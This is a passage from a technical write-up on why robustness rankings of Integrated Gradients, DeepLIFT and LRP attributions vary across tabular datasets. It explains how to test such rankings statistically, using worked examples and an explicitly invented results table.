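A positive bias makes the jump more gradual for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. For the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-b)$ with $b>0$, the average slope along the line is $z/(z+b)$, where $z$ is the unit's sum at the input. This slope rises gradually from 0 and reaches one half at $z=b$. When $b$ is much smaller than the perturbation, both methods change almost as abruptly as LRP. LRP's disadvantage near kinks therefore depends on the biases the network learns in training.

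To test whether kinks are the cause, an analyst can note which hidden units switch on or off between a record and each of its copies, then compare the methods separately on copies where units switch and copies where none do. When no unit switches, epsilon-LRP's scores change in exact proportion to the feature values. If LRP is less robust than the other methods only on copies where units switch, kinks are the likely reason.

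### Near-ties between features

Around the first record, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT fail on feature order because the two scores, 1 and 1.02, are so close that a small change can reverse them. No attribution there changes by more than 0.05 under any of the three methods, so the methods tie when measured by distance. Around the second record, the largest change is 0.03 for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT but 1.02 for LRP, so only LRP still fails by distance.

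Near-ties are common at the bottom of a feature ranking because any feature close to its baseline value scores near zero. In a standardised column with a normal distribution, about 8% of the values lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero. In one simulation by Koenen and Wright, only ten of the 20 features affected the outcome, and each method had to identify those ten for every record. Methods that use a single baseline, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, did noticeably worse than methods that average over many baselines. When a relevant feature scores as low as the irrelevant ones, it can swap ranks with any of them.

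The way an attribution method splits an interaction also determines which features tie. For $x_1x_2^2$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives one third of the output to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$. Baseline Shapley, the other method that Feng and colleagues study, switches the features from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over the possible sequences. It gives each feature half of the output at every input, so any small extra term in the model would determine their order.

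In the frost study, much of the instability may be features swapping ranks. Besides the usual comparison with single copies, Vascotto and colleagues correlated each record's attribution with a weighted average over its neighbourhood. The correlation with the average was higher for both LRP (89.9% against 76.8%) and Integrated Gradients (97.6% against 89.3%). That fits scores fluctuating around a fairly steady order, but averaging tends to raise such correlations whatever the cause.

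A simple check is to ignore swaps between features whose scores differ by less than, say, 5% of the largest score. If this changes the ranking of the methods, the original ranking depended on near-ties.

### Baseline and standardisation

In the first example, moving the baseline for $x_1$ from 0 to 0.5 halves its score under Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Both methods then change their feature order at $x_2=1.5$ instead of 2, and both score 1 around each of the two records. LRP has no baseline to set, so its scores stay the same.

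Standardisation can change LRP because it moves the zero point. Suppose $x_2$ has an average of 1, and subtracting it gives the centred feature $x_2'$. The same function of the original data now needs no bias in the second unit, which becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2')$. LRP then assigns the second feature a relevance equal to its distance above the average, without a jump, and agrees with the other two methods. Rescaling a column has no such effect if the weights compensate for it, since the slope grows as the value shrinks, but in practice training on rescaled data can produce a different network.

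Some baselines are unstable. Haug and colleagues distinguish static baselines, which are the same for every record, from dynamic ones, which depend on the record. One dynamic baseline is the observation furthest from the record. Suppose a column runs from −3 to 3 and the network adds its value to the output with a weight of 1. Changing the value from 0.01 to −0.01 then moves the baseline from −3 to 3 and the column's attribution from 3.01 to −3.01. Other baselines are drawn at random, and if an analyst draws a new one for each perturbed copy of a record, the robustness score also reflects the variation between draws. LRP uses no baseline, so neither problem can affect it, and a study that uses such a baseline favours LRP.

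*Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, even for a linear model, the value that replaces a deleted feature determines which attribution methods do best in the deletion test of faithfulness. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are among the best when that value is zero, but the best methods are different when it is uniform noise.

An analyst can isolate the baseline's effect on robustness by keeping the network and the copies fixed and recomputing Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline, the column means and a typical record. Standardised numerical columns have a mean of zero, so the zero and column-mean baselines are identical there, and the typical record is needed for comparison.

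### The path of Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients uses the gradient at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input, while DeepLIFT uses only the two ends and LRP uses only the input. The function's behavior between the two ends can therefore affect only Integrated Gradients. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha moved a small bump in a function around a circle and recorded the attribution at (1, 1). The bump always stayed far from that point, but the attribution changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the line from the baseline to the point.

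Such distant structure probably matters less for robustness than for the attribution itself. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) note in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* that if the input moves by $\eta$, the point at a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline moves by only $t\eta$. A point a tenth of the way along moves only a tenth as far as the input, so a bump there must be very sharp to make two copies differ.

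They use this to bound how much their own variant can change. One part of their bound also applies to ordinary Integrated Gradients, ignoring terms of order $\|\eta\|^2$:

$$\|\Delta \mathrm{IG}\|\le\left(L_f+\tfrac12L_g\,\|x-x'\|\right)\|\eta\|$$

$L_f$ is the network's steepest slope and $L_g$ is the fastest rate at which its gradient changes. The first term comes from the change in the factor $x-x'$, and the second from the change in the average gradient. The factor of one half is the average of $t$. The bound loosens as a record gets further from the baseline. This distance is typically about $\sqrt m$ for $m$ standardised columns, or 2.6 for seven columns and 7.7 for 60, so the bound may allow larger changes in Integrated Gradients on wide tables. However, a ReLU network has no finite $L_g$, and a loose bound does not mean that the attribution changes more.

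A different concern is noise in the gradient. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) models the gradient along the line as a smooth signal plus uncorrelated noise and proposes drawing the baseline at random from the line, which reduces the weight of gradients near the original baseline. With uniform draws, a gradient at position $\alpha$ gets the weight $\alpha$, so the noise variance falls to $\int_0^1\alpha^2d\alpha=1/3$ of its original value. But a constant signal falls to half its original value, so the standard deviation of the noise rises by about 15% relative to the signal. The method therefore helps only if the gradients near the original baseline are mostly noise.

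Myana and colleagues weight the features almost equally wherever the gradients are small. They report attributions that are, on average across eleven image networks, about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method. They acknowledge that more uniform weights distinguish less between features, so part of such a gain can come with a loss of information.

Other variants of Integrated Gradients use a path that is not straight. Guided Integrated Gradients, for example, first moves the features whose gradients are small, and several methods surveyed in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) keep the path close to the data. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) separates the effect of the baseline from that of the path's shape. It proves that if baselines are paired with inputs by optimal transport with squared distances, the best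 path is a straight line, so only the choice of baseline can improve on ordinary Integrated Gradients.

Apart from some tabular regressions in Murphy and Shrestha's paper, these experiments all used images or synthetic functions, and none compares the robustness of the three methods. Feng and colleagues provide some evidence for tables. On additive models, where each feature has a separate effect, Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley agree exactly, although they follow different paths. When Feng and colleagues fitted ReLU networks to 10,000 simulated records, the two methods still differed only slightly for an additive model, and differed more where features interacted. An analyst who suspects that the path is making Integrated Gradients do worse than the other methods should therefore first rule out too few integration steps, then check whether the gap appears mainly on records far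 from the baseline.

### The share of categorical columns

Changing one category in one-hot columns moves the input by $\sqrt2$, about 28 times a numerical step of 0.05. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT have an advantage near many kinks because their scores change gradually where epsilon-LRP's can jump, but over such a long step a gradual change can be as large as a jump. Their advantage may therefore shrink as the share of categorical columns grows.

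Whether changing one feature's category affects other features' scores depends on the network. Under Integrated Gradients, a new housing category changes only the housing score if the model is additive. If housing interacts with income and debt, it can change all three scores.

This is plausible but untested. In the study by Vascotto and colleagues, mushroom is the only purely categorical dataset, but it also has perfect training accuracy and one of the strongest perturbation settings. Any of these three factors could explain its low robustness.

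The Adult dataset is a better test because it has both numerical and categorical features, five of the first and seven of the second, so there is no need to compare different tables. An analyst could perturb only the numerical features of each record, then only the categorical ones, and compare the method rankings on the same network.

### Saturated outputs on easy datasets

A network that separates its classes easily often gives the predicted class a probability very close to 1. When Integrated Gradients is used to explain this probability, the attributions mostly reflect the part of the line from the baseline to the input where the probability rises, which can be far from the input.

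The first example shows this effect when $f$ is multiplied by 20 and passed through a sigmoid. At the record (1, 2.02), $x_1$ raises the logit from the start of the line, but the unit for $x_2$ switches on only about halfway along it. By then the logit is 9.9 and the probability is 0.99995, so $x_2$ can add almost nothing. Integrated Gradients gives about 0.50 to $x_1$ and less than 0.0001 to $x_2$, and keeps this order in all four copies.

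DeepLIFT gives (0.248, 0.252). The sigmoid multiplies both DeepLIFT scores by the same factor, so they remain nearly tied and their average correlation stays at 0. LRP's order doesn't change either. Saturation alone raises Integrated Gradients' correlation from 0 to 1 and separates it from DeepLIFT, although the two methods give identical results when they explain the logit.

Saturation can also make Integrated Gradients less accurate if it uses few steps. Suppose the logit rises evenly from 0 to 30 along the line. With 20 steps, only the first two or three points fall where the probability is still rising noticeably, and the scores add up to 0.31 instead of 0.50. When features take effect at different points on the line, such errors can change the order of the features.

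The networks in Vascotto and colleagues' study end in a softmax, and their training accuracy was 100% on the mushroom dataset and about 99.5% on the cancer dataset. Saturation is therefore likely on both, though accuracy does not prove it, because a network can classify every example correctly while giving the correct class a probability of only 0.9. Explaining both the logit and the probability on the same network would settle the question without retraining.

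### Depth and activation

With the same baseline and enough integration steps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT can give different attributions for the logit only if the network has two or more hidden layers, as in the two-layer example above.

A network can also behave too simply for the methods to differ, even if its architecture allows them to. Ancona and colleagues trained a very shallow network to classify film reviews and found that it behaved almost linearly, with each word contributing independently of its context, so all the methods they tested were equivalent. If the outcome in a tabular dataset is close to a weighted sum of the features, the ranking of the methods may depend on tiny differences.

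On the bank dataset, Vascotto and colleagues' larger Model 2 had the best ROC curve, which measures how well robustness scores predict whether their three networks agree on a record. They suggest from this result that a deeper network gives more robust explanations on that dataset, but the curve does not measure how much the explanations change.

Kinks in the activation function can make LRP attributions jump in a ReLU network. The ocean networks use tanh, which has no kinks, so LRP cannot jump for that reason there. For images, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that training with a smooth activation and two other safeguards raised the similarity between original and perturbed attributions by about 30 to 40 percentage points for gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients. LRP started from a higher level and also improved. A change that helps one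 method more than another can alter their order, but this experiment does not isolate the effect of the activation because it changed all three safeguards together.

An experiment to isolate the effect of depth would train networks with one, two and four hidden layers on the same dataset, with several sets of starting weights for each depth and similar accuracy across all the networks.

### The LRP rule

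In the first example, LRP changes its feature order at a point that depends on the rule:

| Rule | Value of $x_2$ at which the order changes |
|---|---|
| Epsilon, $\epsilon=0$ | 1.00 |
| Epsilon, $\epsilon=0.1$ | 1.26 |
| Gamma, $\gamma=0.25$ | 1.45 |
| z⁺ (gamma without limit) | 2.00 |

On the same data and network, LRP with $\gamma=0.25$ scores 1 around both records and is vulnerable around 1.45 instead. With the z⁺ rule, LRP gives the same attributions as Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, and the reversal disappears.

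A large $\epsilon$ also smooths the jump. Computing LRP as gradient times input requires no $\epsilon$, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out. Comparing that version with a library's epsilon rule on a ReLU network therefore shows how much of LRP's robustness comes from $\epsilon$, provided that the library keeps the biases.

For the gamma rule, Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, proved a limit on how much the scores can grow on the way back through $L$ layers:

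$$\sum_i|e_i|\;\le\;|f(x)|\cdot\prod_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1+\gamma+c_l}{1+\gamma-c_l}$$

The left side is the total size of the scores, and $f(x)$ is the explained output. The number $c_l$ is the largest ratio of negative to positive contributions at any unit in layer $l$. If $c_l=0.5$ in every layer, the total size of the scores in a two-layer network is at most 9 times the output with $\gamma=0$ and 5.4 times with $\gamma=0.25$. With four layers, these limits rise to 81 and 30 times the output, so the choice of $\gamma$ matters more in deeper networks.

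The formula limits how large an attribution can be, but not how much it changes between neighbouring inputs. Maess and colleagues treat small attributions as a sign of stability, but warn that very stable attributions can look much the same whichever class they explain. Their proof also leaves out bias terms.

The image results in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* suggest that whether LRP is more robust than Integrated Gradients can depend on the LRP rule. LRP was noticeably more resilient to random noise than Integrated Gradients, while gradient times input was about as sensitive to it as Integrated Gradients. On these ReLU networks, LRP with a negligible $\epsilon$ would have given the same attributions as gradient times input, so LRP's advantage probably came from a different rule.

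Researchers often choose the LRP rule separately for each dataset. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), an earlier paper by Nyiri and Gibaru, identifies this practice as the main problem with the modified rules, but Vascotto and colleagues recommend it in their frost study. Choosing the rule this way may produce better explanations, but "LRP" can then refer to different procedures in different rows of a comparison. Listing each rule as a separate method and running all of them on every dataset removes the ambiguity.

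### Perturbation settings

The size of the perturbation, which Vascotto and colleagues tuned for each dataset, can alone reverse a ranking. In the first example, we can take three records, one at $x_2=2.03$ and two at $x_2=1.10$, and make one copy above and one below each.

| Distance of the copies | Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

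The small step moves the first record past the point where Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT change their order. Only the larger step moves the other two records below 1, where LRP changes its order.

The type of perturbation also matters. In the frost study, Vascotto and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients was less robust to random noise than to medoid-based copies, and that the drop was larger for the rare frost events than for ordinary days. The other methods were also less robust to random noise, but the researchers do not report whether the order of the methods changed.

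Their eight-dataset study does show the two merged explanations changing order. On HELOC with medoid-based copies, the area under the ROC curve was 0.664 for the combined explanation and 0.667 for the averaged attributions. With random copies, the combined explanation moved ahead, with 0.626 against 0.588. The 0.003 gap is too small to be strong evidence of a difference, and the area under the curve measures agreement between networks, not robustness itself.

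Measuring all three methods on each dataset at several step sizes, such as 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, would show whether their curves cross.

### Chance

When two methods are almost equally robust, the choice of test records, the random copies or the network's starting weights can determine which one ranks higher. Small test sets make this worse. In the cancer dataset of Vascotto and colleagues, the three networks disagree on only four of the 50 test records. The areas under the ROC curve, 0.735 and 0.740 with medoid-based copies, depend on how those four records rank among the rest.

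Chance would also produce some variation in the ranking, even if the datasets had no effect on it. If the three methods were equally robust everywhere and their order on each dataset were random, the probability that the same method came last on all eight datasets would be 1 in 2,187.

An analyst can estimate the role of chance by retraining the network several times on one dataset and drawing new test records and copies each time. If the order of the methods changes as often between these repetitions as it does between datasets, chance is enough to explain the reversal.

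## How to test a ranking across datasets and models

Retraining networks on one dataset can show whether a ranking on that dataset is due to more than chance. A claim about tabular data in general needs results from many datasets and a design fixed before the results come in.

### Why the dataset is the unit of analysis

Suppose the bank scores 10,000 loan applicants and finds that DeepLIFT's robustness exceeds that of Integrated Gradients by 0.03 on average. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 between applicants, its standard error is $0.3/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.003$, and the 95% interval runs from 0.024 to 0.036. That interval reflects only the variation between applicants on the same network. They all share the same columns, correlations and kinks, so anything in this table that favours DeepLIFT favours it in every sample. The interval doesn't measure how the difference varies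 between tables.

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) uses "sample size" to mean the number of datasets, regardless of how many records each contains. Comparisons of classifiers usually use well below 30 datasets and can use as few as five.

Psychologists call the same mistake the fixed-effect fallacy, a name dating to Clark (1973). An experimenter shows 20 nouns and 20 verbs to many people and draws a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, although another 40 words might have given the opposite result. Yarkoni, in *The generalizability crisis*, explains the error by distinguishing fixed effects from random effects. Researchers replicating a study must keep its fixed effects the same to answer the same question. A random effect is a sample from a population, and a replication may use a different sample. In a comparison of attribution methods,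 the three methods are fixed. The datasets are random if the claim is about tabular data in general, and fixed if it is only about the datasets tested.

The closest case in psychology to testing on 10,000 records from one table is a replication in which more than 2,000 participants at 31 sites all watched the same video. It found that people who describe a criminal's face in words become worse at recognising it. Yarkoni reanalysed the data and added a term for variation between videos. With only one video, Yarkoni couldn't estimate that variation and had to assume its size. Even with an assumed variance of 0.05, less than the 0.075 estimated between sites, the 95% interval for the effect included negative values.

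Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, simulated brain-imaging experiments to see when ignoring variation between stimuli does the most damage. Allowing for moderate variation reduced the standardised effect (the estimate divided by its uncertainty) by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli, but by only 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli. A study that scores very many records from very few tables resembles the first case, with records as the participants and tables as the stimuli.

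### The procedure, in order

1. State the population that the claim is about. An example is "public classification tables with 5 to 100 features and at least 1,000 records, explained on fully connected ReLU networks". Every limit in this sentence is also a limit on the conclusion.

2. Choose the datasets by a rule written down in advance. The analyst can take every table in a repository that fits the description, or draw tables at random from the full list. Near-copies should count once, because two extracts from the same census are hardly independent observations. Demšar simulated researchers who pick the datasets that suit their preferred classifier, and remarked that doing this in a real evaluation would count as cheating.

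3. Train several architectures on each dataset, and each architecture from several random seeds. The architectures should be the same for every table, or their effect will be impossible to separate from that of the data. It helps to let the seed control the split into training and test records as well as the starting weights. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each, and found that resampling the data changed a model's measured performance more than any other source within training did. Attributions might behave differently, but nobody can tell if the split never changes.

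4. Fix the method settings and the perturbation rule before seeing any results. The settings include the baseline, the number of integration steps, the LRP rule and the output to explain. For perturbations, the analyst needs a rule that gives a definite answer on every table, such as a step of 0.05 everywhere, or the largest step at which 95% of copies keep their class. Pilot tables are useful for finding sensible settings, but they shouldn't be part of the final comparison. The plan should also say what happens to all-zero attributions.

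5. Score the same records and the same altered copies with every method. Some records are hard to explain robustly with any method, and taking the difference between two methods on each record removes that shared difficulty. Suppose both methods' scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 and correlate at 0.8 across records. The difference then has a standard deviation of 0.095, compared with 0.212 if each method had its own records. Separate samples would need five times as many records for the same precision.

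6. Keep the results for every dataset, architecture and seed. The analyses below need them, and a single grand average can't be taken apart afterwards.

The fourth step matters because many different choices are reasonable. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) ranked 13 methods under 288 combinations of such choices. The rankings varied considerably less once the performance measure and the datasets were fixed. An analyst who chooses the measure last can therefore determine much of the ranking through that choice.

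### Splitting the variance

Let $d$ be the difference in robustness between two methods on one record. It has an average $\mu$ over the whole population of tables, plus a deviation for each source of variation:

$$d_{jklr}=\mu+D_j+A_{jk}+S_{jkl}+E_{jr}$$

Here $D_j$ is the deviation of dataset $j$, $A_{jk}$ that of architecture $k$ on this dataset, $S_{jkl}$ that of seed $l$, and $E_{jr}$ that of record $r$. With $J$ datasets, $K$ architectures, $L$ seeds per architecture and $n$ records per dataset, the squared standard error of the estimated $\mu$ is

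$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{\sigma_D^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{JK}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{JKL}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{Jn}$$

The last term doesn't shrink with the number of networks, because the same records are used for all of them. Only $J$ appears in every denominator. The table uses assumed standard deviations of 0.10 between datasets, 0.05 between architectures, 0.04 between seeds and 0.30 between records.

| Datasets | Networks per dataset | Records per dataset | Networks in total | Standard error |
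|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 15 (3 architectures, 5 seeds) | 10,000 | 15 | 0.105 |
| 8 | 1 | 200 | 8 | 0.043 |
| 8 | 15 (3 architectures, 5 seeds) | 200 | 120 | 0.038 |
| 16 | 1 | 200 | 16 | 0.030 |

For the bank's 10,000 applicants, the standard error of a general claim is thus about 40 times the 0.003 calculated from the records alone. Using sixteen datasets with one network each also gives a more precise estimate of $\mu$ than using eight datasets with 15 networks each, and takes far less training. But the analyst needs several networks per dataset to tell whether results differ between two datasets because of the data or because of the random seed.

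To estimate the four variances, the analyst works from the inside out. The spread between seeds of the same architecture on the same dataset gives $\sigma_S^2$. The averages for the architectures on a dataset have a variance of $\sigma_A^2+\sigma_S^2/L$, so subtracting the seeds' share leaves $\sigma_A^2$. The dataset averages, in turn, have a variance of

$$\sigma_D^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{KL}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{n}$$

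With the numbers above, three architectures, five seeds and 200 records, the last three terms add up to 0.0014. If the observed variance of the dataset averages is 0.0114, subtracting 0.0014 leaves a variance of 0.0100 between datasets, or a standard deviation of 0.10. Software for mixed-effects models can also estimate these variances, even when some combinations are missing. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial for psychologists, shows how to add stimuli as a second random variable beside participants, and datasets can replace stimuli in that model.

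Three datasets are too few to estimate $\sigma_D$ reliably. Even if the three dataset averages follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for $\sigma_D$ runs from about half the estimate to more than six times the estimate.

The formula also leaves out effects that all tables share. If DeepLIFT does relatively better on deeper networks in every table, adding tables won't average out that effect. Researchers usually choose a few architectures deliberately, so it makes sense to treat a shared architecture effect as fixed and report the results separately for each depth.

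### Counting wins

The simplest test across datasets is the sign test, which counts the datasets on which one method beats the other and ignores the size of each win. If the two methods were equally good, each would win on any given dataset with probability one half. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a count at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction. If one method wins on all three datasets in a study, $p=2\times(1/2)^3=0.25$, so two equally good methods would produce such a result in a quarter of three-dataset studies.

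| Datasets | Wins needed for p below 0.05 | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | out of reach | 0.25 for 3 wins |
| 5 | out of reach | 0.063 for 5 wins |
| 6 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.021 |
| 15 | 12 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.041 |

In a two-sided sign test, a method needs at least six datasets to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, and it must win on all six. With eight datasets, seven wins give p = 0.070, which is above the threshold.

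The table of critical values in Demšar's paper is too lenient. It is labelled two-tailed, but its entries match a one-tailed test. It lists five wins out of five as significant at 0.05, and the paper's own example, 11 wins out of 14, has a two-tailed p-value of 0.057.

A confidence interval is often more useful than the p-value. A method that wins on six of eight tables has an observed win rate of 75%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 35% to 97%, so the data are compatible with a method that wins on nearly all tables or one that loses on most of them.

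One of the three methods can come last on several datasets by chance. If the methods were equally robust, the probability that some method comes last on all of three datasets would be $3\times(1/3)^3$, or 1 in 9. The probability is 1 in 27 only if the analyst named the method beforehand. With eight datasets, some method would come last on at least four of them 74% of the time.

Demšar argues against counting only the wins that are statistically significant within a dataset. Some researchers do this because the other wins could be luck. But if method A beat method B on all 1,000 datasets tested, never significantly, luck could explain any single win but not all 1,000.

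### Eight invented datasets

The next table has invented robustness scores for eight datasets, averaged over records and networks. The networks have two hidden layers, so Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT can differ. Ranks are in brackets, with 1 for the most robust method. The last column, used later, gives the average share of hidden units that switch on or off between a record and its copies.

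| Dataset | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | LRP | Units that switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 (3) | 0.86 (1) | 0.84 (2) | 4% |
| B | 0.74 (3) | 0.82 (1) | 0.80 (2) | 5% |
| C | 0.88 (3) | 0.90 (2) | 0.93 (1) | 2% |
| D | 0.62 (3) | 0.70 (2) | 0.88 (1) | 1% |
| E | 0.85 (2) | 0.87 (1) | 0.82 (3) | 3% |
| F | 0.91 (2) | 0.89 (3) | 0.92 (1) | 6% |
| G | 0.84 (1) | 0.82 (2) | 0.70 (3) | 9% |
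| H | 0.95 (1) | 0.85 (3) | 0.86 (2) | 8% |
| Mean rank | 2.25 | 1.875 | 1.875 | |

Integrated Gradients comes last on four of the eight, twice as often as either LRP or DeepLIFT, and a reader could easily take that for a pattern.

The Friedman test asks whether the mean ranks $R_i$ of $k$ methods on $N$ datasets are further apart than chance would put them:

$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_i R_i^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

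With $N=8$ and $k=3$, the factor in front is 8. The squared mean ranks add up to 12.094, and the term to subtract is 12, so the statistic is $8\times0.094=0.75$. To be significant at 0.05, it would have to reach 5.99 by the usual chi-squared approximation, or 6.25 according to exact tables for eight datasets. Demšar advises using exact tables unless there are more than ten datasets and more than five methods. A correction by Iman and Davenport makes the approximate test less conservative, but the result is still not significant, with a statistic of 0.34 against a critical value of 3.74.

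When the Friedman test does find a difference, the Nemenyi test looks for the pairs responsible. Two methods differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least a critical difference apart:

$$\mathrm{CD}=q_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}=2.343\sqrt{\frac{12}{48}}=1.17$$

For three methods at the 0.05 level, $q_\alpha=2.343$. The largest gap between mean ranks in the table is 0.375. Even if Integrated Gradients came last on six datasets and second on the other two, while DeepLIFT and LRP had equal mean ranks, the gap would be 1.125, just short of the critical difference.

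The two tests can also disagree. Demšar compared four versions of a decision-tree learner on 14 datasets and found a significant Friedman statistic, but the largest gap in mean rank was 1.18, below the critical difference of 1.25. The right conclusion was that some of the versions differ, but that there was too little data to identify which.

For two methods, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses more information than counting wins. The analyst ranks the differences from smallest to largest by absolute size, then adds up the ranks of each method's wins. For LRP minus Integrated Gradients, the eight differences are +0.04, +0.06, +0.05, +0.26, −0.03, +0.01, −0.14 and −0.09. The positive differences have ranks 3, 5, 4, 8 and 1, which add up to 21, and the negative ones have ranks 2, 7 and 6, which add up to 15. With eight datasets, the smaller sum must be 3 or less for significance at 0.05, so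 15 is far from significant.

The Wilcoxon test assumes that a larger difference in scores matters more, whichever dataset it comes from. This is questionable for robustness scores, because the same swap of two features in a ranking lowers the Spearman correlation more when the table has few features than when it has many. Averaging scores over datasets or using a t-test relies on this assumption even more, while the sign test doesn't require it.

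### The trouble with mean ranks

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object to the Nemenyi test because its result for two methods depends on which other methods are in the study. In one of their examples, methods A and B each win on ten of 20 datasets, by equal margins. A direct comparison finds no difference ($p=1$). When three more methods are added, the mean ranks of A and B differ by 1.5, which exceeds the critical difference of about 1.4, so the test finds A and B significantly different.

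This problem arises in practice with LRP, because treating each rule as a separate method makes clear what a study compared but also adds several similar methods to the pool. Suppose an analyst tests Integrated Gradients and three LRP rules on 24 datasets. On 12 of them, Integrated Gradients comes first, followed by the gamma rule and then the other two rules. On the other 12, the gamma rule comes first, followed by the other two rules and then Integrated Gradients. The two leading methods come first equally often, but the gamma rule has a mean rank of 1.5 and Integrated Gradients has 2.5. That gap exceeds the critical difference of 0.96, so the gamma rule would be significantly more robust under the Nemenyi test.

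The extra methods can also hide a real difference. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 20 datasets on which B was usually better than A. The sign test detected this difference in 94% of the simulations, but the mean-rank test detected it in under 5% when the pool included three much better methods. They also compared two classifiers using real results for seven classifiers on 54 datasets, placing the same pair in ten different pools of four. The mean-rank test found a significant difference between the two in seven pools but not in the other three, although their accuracies were the same in all ten.

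They recommend comparing each pair directly with a sign test or a Wilcoxon test, then correcting for the number of pairs. Three attribution methods make three pairs, so Bonferroni's correction, the simplest, divides 0.05 by three and requires a p-value below 0.0167 for each pair. Six wins out of six are no longer enough, but seven out of seven are, with a p-value of 0.0156. Holm's procedure applies this strict limit only to the smallest p-value, then applies limits of 0.025 and 0.05 to the next two, stopping at the first that fails. García and Herrera (2008) describe more powerful corrections for comparing all pairs, which matter more when there are many methods.

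### Probabilities instead of p-values

A p-value can't show that two methods are equally robust, or that a difference between them is large enough to matter. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) proposes Bayesian tests that address both problems. The analyst first sets a region of practical equivalence, the range of differences too small to care about. For classifiers, the paper suggests treating accuracies within one percentage point of each other as equivalent. The test then gives the probabilities that the first method is practically better, that the second is, and that the two are practically equivalent.

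Their results for 54 datasets show that the two approaches can lead to very different conclusions. For two decision-tree learners, one a slight variant of the other, the ordinary signed-rank test gave a p-value that rounds to zero, while the Bayesian version put the probability of practical equivalence at 1.000. For two relatives of the naive Bayes classifier, the p-value was 0.654, which permits no conclusion, while the Bayesian probability of practical equivalence was 0.956.

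The Bayesian sign test can be done by hand. If LRP and Integrated Gradients count as equivalent when they differ by 0.02 or less, LRP is practically better on four datasets in the invented table, Integrated Gradients is practically better on three, and they tie on F. The prior adds half a dataset to the tie, so the totals are 4, 3 and 1.5. Dividing each total by their sum, 8.5, gives the expected shares among all datasets of this kind: LRP is better on 47%, Integrated Gradients is better on 35%, and there is no practical difference on 18%. The full distribution of these shares gives a 66% probability that LRP is better on more datasets than Integrated Gradients is. This result favors LRP only slightly, and a bank could reasonably ignore it.

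There is no standard region of practical equivalence for robustness. Whether the difference between Spearman correlations of 0.85 and 0.87 matters depends on the number of features and what the scores are used for. Researchers should choose the region, like every other setting, before looking at the results.

A hierarchical model, the Bayesian form of a random-effects model, also uses the uncertainty within each dataset. It treats each dataset's true difference as a draw from a population of datasets, and estimates the centre and spread of that population. A table with 50 test records then counts for less than one with 1,000. Benavoli and colleagues let the population follow a Student distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails, so that a single extreme dataset affects the centre less. They wrote the model for classifiers under cross-validation. For attributions, the part that describes variation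 within a dataset would have to cover architectures, seeds and records instead. The result also depends somewhat on the prior for how heavy the tails are, so it is worth trying more than one.

### How many datasets are enough

*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) lists having too few datasets as a basic limitation of comparison studies, because performance varies so much between datasets. Suppose LRP is more robust than Integrated Gradients on 75% of all tabular datasets. In a study of eight datasets, the sign test gives a significant result only if LRP wins on all eight, and the chance of that is only 10%. The chance of a significant result rises to 62% with 20 datasets and 80% with 30.

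If the analyst cares about the size of the difference, a formula from *The Resolution Hypothesis* helps. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) is about comparing methods that improve AI agents through repeated runs, but the arithmetic is the same. For paired differences across datasets, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, it becomes

$$N\approx\frac{7.85}{\Delta^2}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{M}\right)$$

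where $\Delta$ is the difference to detect, $\tau^2$ the variance between datasets, and $\sigma^2/M$ the noise left after $M$ repeated measurements on each. The factor 7.85 is $(1.960+0.842)^2$, where the two numbers are the points on the normal distribution that correspond to the chosen significance level and chance of success. The differences between LRP and Integrated Gradients in the invented table have a standard deviation of 0.12. Detecting an average difference of 0.10 would take about 11 datasets, a difference of 0.05 about 45, and the observed 0.02 about 280. More records or seeds lower only the $\sigma^2/M$ part. That can still be worthwhile: in the agent study, the noise of single evaluations was the larger part on three of four benchmarks, and averaging it away cut the number of runs needed on one of them from 23 to 3.

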